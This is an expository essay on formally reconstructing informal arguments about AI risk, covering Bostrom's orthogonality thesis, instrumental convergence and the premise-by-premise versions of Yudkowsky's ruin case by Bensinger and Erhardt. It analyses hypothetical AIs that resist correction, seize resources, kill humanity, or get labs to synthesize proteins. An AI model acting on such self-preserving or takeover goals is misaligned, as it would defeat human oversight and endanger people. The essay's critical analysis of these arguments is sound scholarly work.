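# Reconstructing informal arguments about AI risk in formal and ontological frameworks

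## What it means to reconstruct an argument

Reconstructing an argument means restating it in a stricter vocabulary than its author used. The result may be a list of numbered premises, a product of probabilities, a theorem, or a system of categories and relations. Philosophers have long done this with old texts. Over the past fifteen years or so, philosophers and some computer scientists have done it with arguments about artificial intelligence, because many of the best-known arguments that advanced AI is or is not dangerous first appeared in essays, blog posts, dialogues and parables. An essay can persuade people without stating every claim its conclusion depends on. Anyone who reconstructs it has to write those claims down, and readers can then ask whether they are true and whether they are really the author's.

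In *Reconstructing Arguments* (2014), the philosopher Georg Brun divides the work into stages. An interpreter extracts the argumentation from a text, breaks it into individual arguments, puts each into a standard form, translates it into a logical formalism and tries to prove it valid. The goals of these stages partly conflict, and later stages can prompt changes to earlier ones. For example, a failed proof may send the interpreter back to the text. Brun models the process as a search for reflective equilibrium, in which the interpreter adjusts readings, formulas and general principles until they cohere.

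### One sentence in three vocabularies

Take the sentence "AI will be smarter than us, so we will lose control of it." Written as premises and a conclusion, it might become:

1. Some future AI systems will be smarter than every human.
2. Humans cannot control anything that is smarter than every human.
3. Therefore, humans will be unable to control some future AI systems.

An argument is *valid* if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. It is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. The argument above is valid. Its soundness depends largely on line 2, which does not appear in the original sentence. Line 2 is an *implicit premise*, and an argument that leaves a premise unstated is an *enthymeme*.

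Informal arguments are usually enthymemes, meaning that they leave some premises unstated. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2020), in *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca*, formalized part of a debate on the ethics of climate engineering and remark that missing premises seem even more common in real-life debates than in philosophical arguments. They treat every argument as a deduction, so any fault must lie in a premise, and a reader who rejects the conclusion must identify which one. They use a theorem prover to check whether a conclusion follows from a set of assumptions, a model finder to look for a situation in which the assumptions hold and the conclusion fails, and tools called "hammers" to look for a minimal set of premises that suffices. These programs can help expose a missing or unnecessary premise, but they cannot determine whether the argument's author believed the premise added to fill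 a gap.

Line 2 has another problem. A chess program plays better than every human, and anyone can close the window it runs in. So if "smarter" means "better at some set of intellectual tasks", line 1 is easy to support and line 2 is false. Line 2 becomes plausible only if "smarter" means something like "better at getting its way against opposition", and then line 1 needs evidence of a quite different sort. Using one word in two senses, so that an argument only appears valid, is *equivocation*. Symbols make it easy to see. Let A stand for "is a future AI system", S for "is smarter than every human" and C for "is controllable by humans":

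∃x(Ax ∧ Sx); ∀x(Sx → ¬Cx); therefore ∃x(Ax ∧ ¬Cx).

The proof works only if S has the same meaning in both premises. If the interpreter uses T for the meaning the second premise needs, the argument requires a third premise, ∀x(Sx → Tx), which means that anything that beats every human at the tasks also beats every human in a contest of wills. Much of the disagreement about AI risk is about claims of this kind.

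The same sentence looks different as a probability. Write S now for the event that someone builds such a system and L for the event that humans lose control of AI. Then

P(L) = P(S) · P(L | S) + P(¬S) · P(L | ¬S).

Someone who puts P(S) at 0.8 and P(L | S) at 0.3 (invented figures) gets 0.24 from the first term. A conditional probability has replaced the universal claim about everything smarter than humans, so a sceptic can answer with a lower number instead of a flat denial. The second term also covers losing control of a system that is *not* smarter than everybody, which the numbered argument leaves out. But the formula gives no reasons for the figure of 0.3, and it has a probability where the original sentence had "will".

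In the third vocabulary, every word must refer to a definite kind of thing. Suppose AI systems and human organizations are kinds of object, capabilities are something objects have, and control is a relation between an organization and a system over a stretch of time. Someone must then decide whether "smarter" compares whole systems or only their capabilities at a given task, and whether "us" means individuals, a company, a state or the species. "Losing control" becomes an event that ends the control relation, so the original sentence presupposes that humans control the system at some point. The numbered version dropped this presupposition, since "unable to control" is also true of something nobody ever controlled. This is a small failure of *fidelity*, the degree to which a reconstruction keeps the claims, strength and inferences of its source text. It is easy to overlook because the numbered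 version is tidy and valid.

### Charity, and whose argument it is

Since the text does not supply the missing premise, the interpreter needs a rule for choosing one. The usual rule is the *principle of charity*, which is to prefer the most reasonable reading the text allows. Neil Wilson named the principle in 1958–59, in work on proper names. He proposed identifying whom a speaker means by "Caesar" by picking the individual who makes the largest number of the speaker's statements about Caesar true. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson extended the idea to the interpretation of whole languages, and Davidson, quoted in *A New Approach to Charity*, called charity "not an option, but a condition of having a workable theory". The principle has a more modest use in analyzing arguments, where Fuenmayor and Benzmüller take it to mean aiming for a formalization that makes the argument valid and its assumptions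 consistent and as few as possible.

"Most reasonable" doesn't specify whose standards apply. Stevens (2025), in *Avoiding toxic charity in argumentation*, distinguishes *egocentric* charity, which makes the argument strong from the interpreter's point of view, from *emic* charity, which makes it strong from the arguer's, and holds that only a combination of the two avoids the harms that critics attribute to charitable reading. For example, an economist who reads an essay on AI takeover might fill a gap in its argument with a premise she finds convincing about competition between firms, when the essay's author meant a claim about how any powerful planner behaves. Her version may well be the better argument, but the author might not recognize it as the one the essay made.

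Some people improve arguments in this way on purpose. In *A Dialogic Exercise*, a dialogue about argument analysis, the character Charmides maintains that we analyse an argument to find out whether its conclusion is true. On that view, an interpreter may freely add claims and evidence, a practice now often called "steelmanning". This is respectable, but it produces the best argument that the text suggests, and refuting that argument does not yet refute the author. The author also earns no credit for premises that somebody else supplied. *Charity Principles in Philosophical Argumentation* (2025) defends treating principles of charity as pragmatic rules of interpretation and not merely as moral or epistemic duties. This seems right, because a historian of the debate and a policymaker who must act on its conclusion have reason to read the same essay with different amounts of generosity. Theories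 of authorial intention are more relevant to the historian's task than to the policymaker's.

Brun and Betz (2016), in *Analysing Practical Argumentation*, cite Dale Jacquette's observation that strengthening a stated premise or weakening the conclusion is sometimes more charitable than adding a premise. In the example, an interpreter could change "we will lose control" to "we might lose control" and would then need only the premise that humans *might* fail to control something smarter than every human. The weaker version is much easier to defend, but it is also less alarming, and an author who wrote "will" may have meant it. Brun and Betz add that an interpreter need not state everything implicit, because even a complete argument rests on many presuppositions that nobody would think of listing.

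### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

Sometimes the weak point in an argument is an inexact word, such as "smarter", "control", "power" or "goal", rather than a missing line. In the 1940s, the Vienna Circle philosopher Rudolf Carnap described *explication*, a method of replacing an inexact concept (the *explicandum*) with a more exact one (the *explicatum*). In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he required the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2017), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, argue that fruitfulness mattered most to him. Carnap's example was Piscis, his name for the concept that zoologists substituted for the everyday concept of a fish. Piscis excludes whales, and he wrote that the two concepts "do not even approximately coincide", but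 zoologists could state many more general laws about Piscis.

Explication begins with an informal step. Carnap recommended clarifying what the old term is supposed to cover, with examples of intended uses and of uses not intended, before defining anything. Dutilh Novaes and Reck give an example of what can go wrong without this step. In 1990 John Etchemendy objected that Alfred Tarski's definition of logical consequence misses the "intuitive notion" of consequence, but he did not make clear what that notion was, which hampered the later debate. For "smarter", the informal step would mean deciding whether a pocket calculator, a chess program or a well-run company counts. Only then can anyone check whether a definition covers cases the old concept excluded (*overgeneration*) or leaves out cases it covered (*undergeneration*). The definition "scores higher than every human on a fixed battery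 of tests" is exact and simple, but it may overgenerate, if a system can pass the tests and still be very bad at running a shop. It is also not fruitful for the argument about control unless some general truth connects test scores with the ability to resist being controlled.

P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap that replacing an inexact concept with an exact one changes the subject. Carnap's defenders reply that replacement was the aim all along. Brun (2016), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, argues that it is a confusion to describe explications as definitions, and describes them as the re-engineering of concepts for theoretical purposes. But the new concept must stay somewhat similar to the old one to count as an explication of it. Dutilh Novaes and Reck build on this requirement in describing what they call the *paradox of adequate formalization*. A good formalization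 must be faithful to its target, but it must also reveal something about the target that informal thought had missed, which pushes the two to differ. A referee suggested to them that this is only a trade-off between criteria, but they kept the word "paradox". For arguments, at least, the referee's description seems closer to the truth. When a logician shows that an essay's conclusion needs a certain unstated premise, she tells most readers, and perhaps the author, something new without altering any of the essay's claims. Fidelity and novelty conflict more seriously when the formalism forces her to replace the claims themselves.

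One reason to formalize an argument, according to Dutilh Novaes and Reck, is that mechanical procedures can suppress some of the biases of intuitive judgment. Their evidence comes from statistical prediction rules, simple formulas that forecast outcomes from a few measurements. In a typical study that Paul Meehl reviewed in 1954, fourteen trained counsellors predicted students' first-year grades after 45-minute interviews, with access to aptitude tests and a personal statement. A formula that used only high-school grades and one aptitude test was more accurate than eleven of them. Formulas are also more consistent. Expert radiologists shown the same chest X-ray on different days contradict their own verdict 20% of the time, whereas a formula returns the same answer for the same input. This evidence supports formalizing arguments about AI risk only indirectly, because a reconstruction of an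 argument about human extinction can't be checked against a few hundred past cases, whereas the formula's predictions could be checked against students' actual grades.

Every gain in exactness also leaves something out. Dutilh Novaes and Reck trace the concept of a deductive argument from the debating practices of Plato's Academy to Aristotle's definition of a *syllogismos*, and from there to his formal system. The definition requires the conclusion to follow of necessity, so it excludes the inductions, analogies and examples that debaters used all the time. The formal system kept only two-premise arguments built from sentences of forms such as "All A is B" and "No A is B". Writers on AI risk rely heavily on analogies and parables, which a deductive restatement of their work is likely to lose.

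### What would show that a formula captures a sentence?

Brun (2023), in *Logical Forms*, describes two tests of whether a formalization is correct. The first compares truth conditions. Suppose someone formalizes "Beth was amused, because Alf ate asparagus ice cream" as p ∧ q, "Beth was amused and Alf ate asparagus ice cream". If both things happened but Beth was amused by something else, the formula is true and the sentence is false, so the formula is incorrect. The second test compares inferences, and the formula fails this one too. p ∧ q follows from p and q as separate premises, but the facts that Beth was amused and that Alf ate the ice cream don't justify concluding that she was amused because he ate it. Both tests matter for arguments about AI risk, which depend heavily on words like "because", "so" and "in order to".

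Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda make the inferential test central. They think of a formalization more as a map of the inferences in which a sentence takes part than as a translation. Reinmuth (2020) quotes their 2017 condition of *reliability*, under which a formula is adequate only if the plain-language instances of every valid argument form containing it are intuitively correct arguments. Their principle of *ambitiousness* favours the formula that accounts for more of the intuitively correct arguments in which the sentence occurs. These principles work against each other. For example, formalizing a whole paragraph as the single letter p is quite reliable, but almost nothing can be proved from it. Peregrin and Svoboda also ask for transparency and parsimony.

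Even together these tests can fail to decide. The standard illustration is an argument traditionally attributed to Augustus De Morgan: every horse is an animal, so every head of a horse is a head of an animal. Let Hx mean "x is a horse", Jx "x is an animal" and Ixy "x is a head of y". The usual formalization of the conclusion is

∀x(∃y(Hy ∧ Ixy) → ∃y(Jy ∧ Ixy)).

Timm Lampert and Michael Baumgartner proposed a rival in 2010:

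∀x((Hx ∧ ∃yIyx) → (Jx ∧ ∃yIyx)).

The rival formula also follows from the premise, and comparing truth conditions does not rule it out, because nobody can sensibly describe a case in which a horse is not an animal. Yet it is the wrong formula because, as Brun points out in *Adequate Formalization and De Morgan's Argument*, it reads "Every horse with a head is an animal with a head". He shows the error by applying the same translation to a different sentence, "Every head of a horse is a horse". The result is ∀x((Hx ∧ ∃yIyx) → Hx), a truth of logic, although the sentence is false. He concludes that formalization has to be systematic, meaning that a method of translation that works for one sentence must also work for sentences of the same shape. Similarly, a theorem about AI can be correct and have a conclusion that sounds just like the informal one, yet formalize a different claim.

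Philosophers disagree about how much a formalization can prove. In the standard practice that Brun describes, one adequate formalization that is valid is enough to show that an argument is valid, but one invalid formalization is not enough to show that it is invalid. His example, slightly reworded, is this argument: if every tiger has stripes, then no tiger lacks stripes; no tiger lacks stripes; so every tiger has stripes. Formalized with a single letter for each sentence, it has the form "if p then q; q; therefore p", which is invalid. Formalized with quantifiers that reach inside the sentences, it is valid. So a critic who finds a gap in one formalization of an essay on AI risk has not yet shown that the essay's argument is invalid. The critic would have to show that no adequate formalization closes the gap, which is seldom feasible, so careful critics tend to report which extra premise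 the argument needs. In *Adequate formalization*, Baumgartner and Lampert (2008) draw the more radical conclusion that logic cannot judge informal arguments valid or invalid at all and can only make their structure visible. Even if logic can do more than that, making structure visible is often the most useful thing a reconstruction does.

### Three informal arguments

Three arguments come up again and again in the literature on AI risk, and other writers have reworked each of them in stricter terms.

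The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Nick Bostrom gave it this name and form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The argument is that such skill does not determine which ends to pursue, so a superhumanly capable system could have the final goal of making paperclips. The thesis concerns only what is possible and implies nothing about how often capable systems will have such goals, so a reconstruction that changes "can" to "will" makes it much stronger.

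*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones. Steve Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom named it in 2012. An agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it continues to exist, keeps that goal and has more resources. An agent that plans well will therefore tend to protect itself and acquire resources, even if nobody built it to do so. Omohundro added the qualification that these tendencies appear unless the designers explicitly counteract them.

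Eliezer Yudkowsky's *fragility of value* argument, from the essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), is that what people care about has many parts, and leaving out just one may lose most of what makes the future worth having. His best-known example is boredom. Beings who shared every human value except the wish for novelty might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. Yudkowsky claimed that more than one such omission would be this costly, but not that all of them would be.

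Together, the three claims suggest that a very capable AI could have a goal that differs from ours, that even a slight difference could be disastrous, and that an AI with such a goal would have reasons to resist correction. They do not imply that this will happen, or that it is likely. Showing either would require at least one more premise, about which goals the methods actually used to build AI tend to produce.

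### Two meanings of "ontology"

A *formal ontology* is an explicit system of categories and relations that specifies what kinds of things exist in some domain. It includes statements such as "every AI system is an artefact" and "no artefact is an event", usually written in a logical language so that a program can check them for contradictions and derive consequences. The hard part is deciding which category a familiar word refers to. A machine's "goal", for example, might be a passage in a design document, a state inside the machine, or what ontologists call a role or a disposition.

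Writers on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, use "ontology" differently, to mean the set of concepts an AI system uses to represent the world. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) uses the word in this sense. It considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world, and which then replaces that model. If the new model contains nothing that corresponds to "human", it is unclear what a goal about humans now means. People write formal ontologies deliberately and can read them, whereas a trained system learns its ontology, and researchers have to infer it from the system's behaviour and internal workings. From here on, "formal ontology" refers to the written kind, and "internal concepts" to whatever an AI has learned.

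Reconstructions in logic, probability, decision theory and formal ontology look so different that it helps to ask the same four questions about each. Did the interpreter start from a whole essay, one passage or somebody's summary? Which vocabulary did the interpreter use? What did the reconstruction reveal that readers of the original could not easily see? What changed in the claims, their strength or the steps between them? In the toy example, the interpreter translated thirteen words into first-order logic. The translation revealed a hidden premise and a shift in the meaning of "smarter", and it changed "lose control" to "be unable to control".

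## Yudkowsky's case for AI ruin, restated as premises for David Chalmers

In the spring of 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers asked on Twitter whether there was a canonical source for "the argument for AGI ruin", preferably one with explicit premises and a conclusion. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. "Ruin" here means that such a machine kills everyone. People gave him various reasons why nobody had clearly improved on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In *AI #8*, an issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) called these reasons excuses and wrote that, given the stakes, somebody had to produce a canonical explanation.

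Yudkowsky himself answered Chalmers, but Chalmers still saw "lots of relevant considerations there but no clear central chain of reasoning" (quoted in Jonathan Erhardt's *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, 2023). Erhardt thought the two had partly talked past each other, because Chalmers kept asking how everything fitted together and Yudkowsky kept pointing to lists of considerations. Chalmers eventually suggested his own formulation. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published another on 7 May, and Erhardt published a third five days later.

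### The source text

The list behind the exchange was MIRI's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, an essay by Yudkowsky. He writes in the preamble that he had tried several times to produce a well-organized list of reasons, had failed, and was publishing "a poorly organized list of individual rants". He explains that people have different ideas about why AGI would be survivable, and each wants their own idea answered first. So he presents the items as true statements that contradict various false beliefs, and most of them read as replies to an imagined objector. In item 5, for example, he responds to the proposal to build only weak and therefore safe systems. Yudkowsky writes that a sponge is very safe, but building one does not stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

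A list of replies is hard to turn into premises because each reply matters only to someone tempted by the objection it answers, so the reader can't tell which replies the conclusion depends on. Yudkowsky also leaves out the foundations. In three preliminary remarks, numbered −3 to −1, he takes the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence for granted and tells readers who doubt them to find a different introduction. He sets a low bar for success, since he would accept an AGI that performs one decisive feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also denies that alignment is impossible in principle, and thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He claims that people will not work out the contents of that textbook before the first attempt at which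 failure is fatal. A reconstruction that concludes safe AGI cannot exist therefore attributes to him a stronger claim than he makes.

### Bensinger's five premises

Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, puts a disclaimer in his title. He did not wait for anyone else at MIRI to endorse the post, and he drew on dozens of earlier texts by Yudkowsky, himself and others, so he was reconstructing a body of writing and not just one essay. Shortened, his argument runs:

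1. *Averting instrumental pressures.* As a strong default, an AGI that understands its situation and does not value human survival for its own sake will want to kill all humans if it can.
2. *Value loading.* As a strong default, AGIs will not value human survival for its own sake.
3. *High early capabilities.* As a strong default, developers will scale early AGIs until they understand their situation and are able to kill everyone.
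4. *Conditional ruin.* If it is very likely that no breakthroughs will come before the invention of AGI, then, given premises 1 to 3, it is very likely that early AGI will kill all humans.
5. *Inadequacy.* It is very likely that no breakthroughs will come before then.
6. Therefore, it is very likely that early AGI will kill all humans.

Premises 1 to 3 also have the rider "absent alignment breakthroughs", and premise 3 excludes breakthroughs in global coordination as well. Premise 5 then claims that these breakthroughs will not occur. If ordinary, incremental engineering does not count as a breakthrough, someone who expects it to make AGI safe can accept premise 5 but should reject premise 1 or 2.

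The phrase "as a strong default" allows for the remaining exceptions. If premise 2 said that AGIs *never* value human survival, a single counterexample would refute it. As a default, it resembles "birds fly", which penguins do not refute. This wording is closer to Yudkowsky's view than a universal claim would be, but the exceptions accumulate across the premises. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the probability of no breakthroughs is 0.9, and that each default holds with probability 0.9 given everything before it. The probability that all four hold is then 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, which few people would call very likely. To reach 0.9 overall, each would need a probability of about 0.974. Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of arithmetic, for reasons discussed with Carlsmith's argument below.

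A paraphrase can easily lose such delicate wording. When one reader asked GPT-4 to simplify the post for schoolchildren, it changed premise 1 to "If AI doesn't value human survival, it might want to harm us." Almost nobody would deny that sentence, but it doesn't imply that extinction is likely.

The argument is valid because of premise 4. If D stands for the three defaults together, N for "it is very likely that no breakthroughs will come" and R for the conclusion, then premise 4 is N → (D → R). Premise 5 is N and premises 1 to 3 together are D, so R follows. But anyone can make any argument valid by adding the premise "if all of these are true, so is the conclusion". The argument's validity therefore doesn't show whether the three defaults support R, which depends on whether premise 4 is true.

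Bensinger anticipates a critic who accepts the three strong defaults but denies that they are jointly strong enough to make premise 4 true. He writes that he could respond by switching to a probabilistic argument, or by stipulating that "strong default" means strong enough to make the premise true. Otherwise, he finds the premise fairly obvious. The stipulation would secure premise 4 but make the first three premises harder to assess. A reader who gave premise 1 a probability of 0.9 would have to ask whether 0.9 was strong enough, and the answer would depend on the probabilities of premises 2 and 3. A single lethal system would be enough to cause ruin, so a few benign AGIs would save nobody unless they stopped the others. This supports Bensinger's case, though premise 4 does not spell it out.

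### Splitting the premises

Premise 1 looks like a single claim about what AGIs will want. Bensinger divides it into these sub-claims:

- **1a.** By default, AGIs will behave as if they have goals, meaning that they select outputs that competently steer the world toward particular states.
- **1b.** For most goals, an AGI that understands its situation will adopt the strategy of killing all humans if it finds a sufficiently cheap and reliable way to do so.
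- **1c.** It is very hard to remove these incentives from an AGI powerful enough for a "pivotal act", an action that prevents anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world.

Yudkowsky's stand-in example of a pivotal act is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI developers rely on. He says he does not advocate this and uses it only to indicate how much power such an act would take. Bensinger explains that 1a and 1b concern the least careful developers, who will build dangerous systems if they make no effort. 1c is the much stronger claim that the most careful developers will fail too. Someone can easily accept 1a and 1b but reject 1c, yet when the three are combined into one premise, rejecting it looks like refusing to take the danger seriously.

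The division also separates 1b from instrumental convergence as Bostrom stated it. Agents with many different goals might want resources without wanting anyone dead. Bensinger says that ordinary convergence is not enough and that the argument needs *catastrophic* convergence, in which a wide variety of goals imply killing everyone if the agent gets the chance. He expects this because humans are potential threats, use resources, and consist of matter an AGI could use for something else.

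For 1a he argues that scientific work is hard enough to require steering one's own thoughts toward results, and that it will be difficult to keep a system that does this internally from steering the outside world. He adds that evolution produced goal-directed reasoners without aiming to. He uses "goal" in a weak sense, which does not require the system to have a model of itself, a single goal or a stable one. The steering may even emerge from several systems together.

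That modesty makes 1a easier to accept and 1b harder. A commenter on Bensinger's post pointed out that 1a gives us only an agent that acts competently on some preferences. Those preferences may be incomplete, with some pairs of options left unranked, or they may not be transitive. In either case, they can't be represented by a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent then need not have one coherent goal that it would want other optimizers to serve. The commenter granted that such an agent could still be dangerous, but thought the case for its being reliably lethal depended heavily on assuming a utility maximizer. This is a possible equivocation on "goal", which may refer to any preferences the agent acts on competently in 1a but to a single coherent objective in 1b.

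Bensinger's answers to similar objections help clarify the thin sense of "goal-directed". He replied that a system is goal-directed if it steers the world to get more novel experience, but not if it just always picks the action least like its previous ones. He thinks the usual instrumental incentives apply to the novelty-seeking system. That seems right, since an agent needs to survive and command resources to keep having new experiences. But other systems that meet the thin definition may have weaker incentives. Another commenter called 1a "the missing step".

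Another objection was that an unaligned AGI would be indifferent to human survival, and would want to kill everyone only if it was confident it could replace all the human work it depends on to operate. The condition "sufficiently cheap and reliable" partly answers this, because a way of killing everyone that cut off the AGI's power supply would not meet it. But the objection then applies to premise 3, because it implies that an AGI would need to be more capable.

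Premise 2 divides into four claims, each ruling out a way around the one before. AGIs will not share human values by default (2a). Instilling all of our core values in one of the first AGIs is next to impossible (2b). Instilling just enough of them for safety is also very hard (2c), and so is getting an AGI to want to perform one specific pivotal act safely (2d). Claim 2b, which comes from the fragility of value argument, is less important than its fame suggests. It does not support premise 2 on its own, because an AGI could lack most human values and still value human survival. Premise 2 therefore depends on 2a and 2c. Bensinger adds that the difficulty is making an AGI pursue human values, not making it understand them. Even a paperclip maximizer would want to understand the humans around it.

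Premise 3 drew the most resistance. Its sub-claims are that some early developers will be able to build dangerously capable AGIs, that many others will soon be able to as well, and that some of them will do it. Bensinger bases the second and third on the history of AI, in which other groups matched GPT-3 in less than ten years. For the first, he relies partly on Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and gets an unwitting person to mix the resulting proteins, which then form a tiny factory. One commenter objected that the premise lumps together understanding one's situation and being able to kill everyone, which are quite different abilities. Commenters also argued that new technology needs experiments as well as thought, so extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Someone pointed out in reply that humans went from having no technology to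 having it almost in a single step. That is a good reason to doubt that returns diminish smoothly, but it does not show that experiments can be skipped.

Bensinger acknowledges that premise 5 is stronger than it needs to be, because a breakthrough could come and still be too small to prevent ruin. He keeps the strong version because he weakly predicts there will be no breakthroughs at all, and because stronger claims, where justified, make the bad outcome look more overdetermined. This is an odd choice for an interpreter, because a critic could refute premise 5 by identifying one real breakthrough, even if the weaker claim, which is all the argument needs, is still true.

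Bensinger also assigns numbered items of *AGI Ruin* to the sub-claims they support. He assigns items 1 and 2 to the claim about dangerous early capabilities, item 4 to the claim about the spread of the technology, items 8 and 11 to 1c, and items 7 and 9 to 2d. Almost everything else he cites, including all of items 12 to 33, supports 2c. He lists no numbered items under 1a or 1b, which rest on ideas that Yudkowsky had told his readers to learn elsewhere.

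Chalmers, who had evidently seen the list of premises, asked for canonical or at least "MIRI-canonical" cases for them, especially 1, 2 and 5. Bensinger knew of no good resource that fully captured MIRI's thinking on 1a, and he did not think MIRI had written a centralized argument for premise 5. The reconstruction thus showed that the literature contained much about the difficulty of instilling safe goals but little about two of the three premises that Chalmers, a sympathetic outsider, most wanted defended.

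### What counts as STEM-level AGI

Bensinger's premises are about "STEM-level AGI", which he defines as AGI with the "basic mental machinery" for reasoning about all the hard sciences roughly as well as humans do. He chose the term partly to exclude GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, which might already be "AGI" on some definitions. Commenters asked which humans he had in mind, and one objected that STEM is a domain, not a level.

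His replies offer several tests for a STEM-level system. It is at least as productive as a scientist who makes varied original contributions to a field that requires understanding the physical world, and it can design experiments and operate equipment. He suggested the top 5% of Americans with STEM doctorates as a rough human benchmark. He was also mostly happy to include any system that would eventually build a superintelligence, given enough time, data and infrastructure.

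These tests do not settle whether the systems of 2026, which are far more capable than GPT-4, meet the threshold. Original work in mathematics is not enough, since Bensinger asks for understanding of the physical world. The requirement to operate equipment seems to exclude a model that designs good experiments for people to carry out. But elsewhere in the post he says that humans who do physical work for an AI are, from its point of view, its actuators, and on that reading the same model might qualify. Nobody can observe "mental machinery" directly, and Bensinger relied on a general impression of GPT-4's outputs when he judged that it lacked some.

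The forecast in the conclusion has the same problem. "Early" means within five years of the invention of STEM-level AGI, and Bensinger dates the invention to when a developer first correctly recognizes that it can build a working system within a year. That could happen inside a company without anyone else noticing, so outsiders cannot tell whether the five years have begun.

### Erhardt's sixteen steps

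Erhardt wrote for analytic philosophers and built his version on utility functions. Steps 1 to 3 explain why alignment matters. Giving a powerful AI a utility function moves the world significantly toward whatever that function ranks highly, so if alignment fails and the function is hostile to human values, the world moves in a hostile direction. The central argument follows, here in shortened form:

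4. Most possible utility functions are hostile to human values.
5. If so, an unreliable process for picking one will most likely pick a hostile one.
6. So an unreliable process will most likely give an AI a hostile function.
7. We will use gradient descent to give AIs their utility functions.
8. Gradient descent is an unreliable process for doing this.
9. So we will most likely give AI a hostile utility function.

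Steps 10 to 13 support step 4. Satisfying a utility function typically takes resources, and resources are limited, so maximizing one function typically gets in the way of others. Steps 14 to 16 support step 8 by analogy with natural selection, which optimized for genetic fitness but produced organisms with other goals that served as proxies for fitness. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, is a similar process. It adjusts a network's internal numbers little by little to reduce a measure of error.

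Erhardt warns that not all of these arguments are deductively valid, and the weakest transition is from step 4 to step 9. Since there are infinitely many possible utility functions, "most" means nothing until someone specifies a way of measuring sets of them. Call that measure μ, let F be the set of functions that are not hostile, and let P(F) be the probability that training produces a member of F. Step 4 says that μ(F) is tiny, and step 9 requires P(F) to be small. The first does not imply the second. The argument needs a further assumption about sampling, for example that

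P(F) ≤ c · μ(F), where c is much smaller than 1/μ(F).

Here c is an upper limit on how much likelier training makes the functions in F than a random draw would. If one function in a billion is non-hostile and training makes such functions at most a thousand times likelier, the probability of getting one is at most one in a million. If training can make them several hundred million times likelier, we learn almost nothing from counting functions. Developers deliberately select for behaviour that people like, so c may be very large, and nobody can estimate it from the size of the space.

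This assumption is easy to miss because the argument uses "unreliable" in two senses. In step 8 it means that the process often misses the intended goal, which is all that the analogy with evolution supports. In step 5 it has to mean that the process picks almost at random. A mediocre darts player usually misses the bull's-eye, but most of her darts still hit the board, even though the board takes up very little of the room. Similarly, human goals such as hunger and sexual desire were not picked at random from all possible goals, because they tracked fitness fairly well in the environment where they evolved.

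Erhardt could repair the argument by adding a version of the fragility of value, on which almost every utility function *close* to the intended one is also hostile. The argument would then only have to assume that training misses the intended function, not that it selects one at random. The added premise is much more contentious than the observation that the space of utility functions is large.

"Hostile" needs similar care. Any two different utility functions are hostile in a weak sense if their holders compete for resources, as when two neighbours want the same parking space. Ruin requires a stronger sense, in which pursuing the AI's utility function leaves people with almost nothing. Whether that happens depends on the scale of the AI's goals and how much power it has.

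The two versions overlap less than their shared subject suggests.

| Claim | Bensinger | Erhardt |
|---|---|---|
| AIs will have goals | Argued for in 1a | Assumed in the talk of utility functions |
| Most goals conflict with ours | 1b, through the strategies that goals make useful | Steps 10–13, through competition for resources |
| Training will not produce the right goals | Premise 2 | Steps 4–9, by counting and unreliability |
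| Early systems will be able to kill everyone | Premise 3 | No premise; "powerful" appears as an adjective |
| No breakthrough will come first | Premise 5 | No premise |
| Developers will use gradient descent, which resembles evolution | Supporting material only | Steps 7 and 14–16 |
| Final conclusion | Very likely, all humans die | Most likely, AI has a hostile utility function |

Erhardt's argument has no premise about capability or timing, so it does not reach the conclusion of extinction. But he states the inference from the space of possible goals to the probable result of training, so a reader can see the gap in it. Bensinger uses the same idea when he cites the enormous variety of possible minds in support of 2a, but as one consideration among several. Bensinger's post drew a long discussion, while Erhardt's drew no comments on LessWrong, the forum where both appeared.

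### Evidence without a central chain

Before listing any premises, Bensinger warned that the actual reason people expect ruin is a probabilistic update on many lines of evidence, not "a crisp deductive argument", and that which observations mattered most varies from person to person. He offered the premises so that people could say which ones they wanted to discuss.

The difference matters when a critic refutes part of an argument. If a deduction needs all its premises and one is false, it gives no support to its conclusion. A case built from accumulated evidence can lose one piece and still support its conclusion. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, a person multiplies the prior odds on a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. To use invented numbers again,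 if the prior odds are 1 to 4 and four independent pieces of evidence each have a ratio of 3, the odds become 81 to 4, or about 95%. If a critic shows that one piece is worthless, the figure falls only to about 87%.

The calculation requires the pieces of evidence to be independent once we assume the hypothesis is true or false. Many of the sources Bensinger collects come from a few people who worked together for years and share assumptions, such as the idea that sufficient intelligence would quickly yield nanotechnology. A critic who undermines a shared assumption weakens several pieces of evidence at once. Some of the evidence is also hard for outsiders to weigh. Bensinger says MIRI's view of how hard alignment is rests largely on a reason given by his colleague Nate Soares, who thinks alignment is hard mainly because he has found it hard to work on. Such testimony is worth something as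 evidence, but it is of little use to a philosopher as a premise.

If the case is cumulative, Chalmers was looking for a central chain of reasoning that did not exist, and Yudkowsky's lists represented the case more accurately than they seemed to. Yudkowsky also objects when readers call one of his points the main one, as a later section describes. But the lists didn't much help anyone decide how far to believe him, because they don't show how strong each consideration is or which ones depend on each other.

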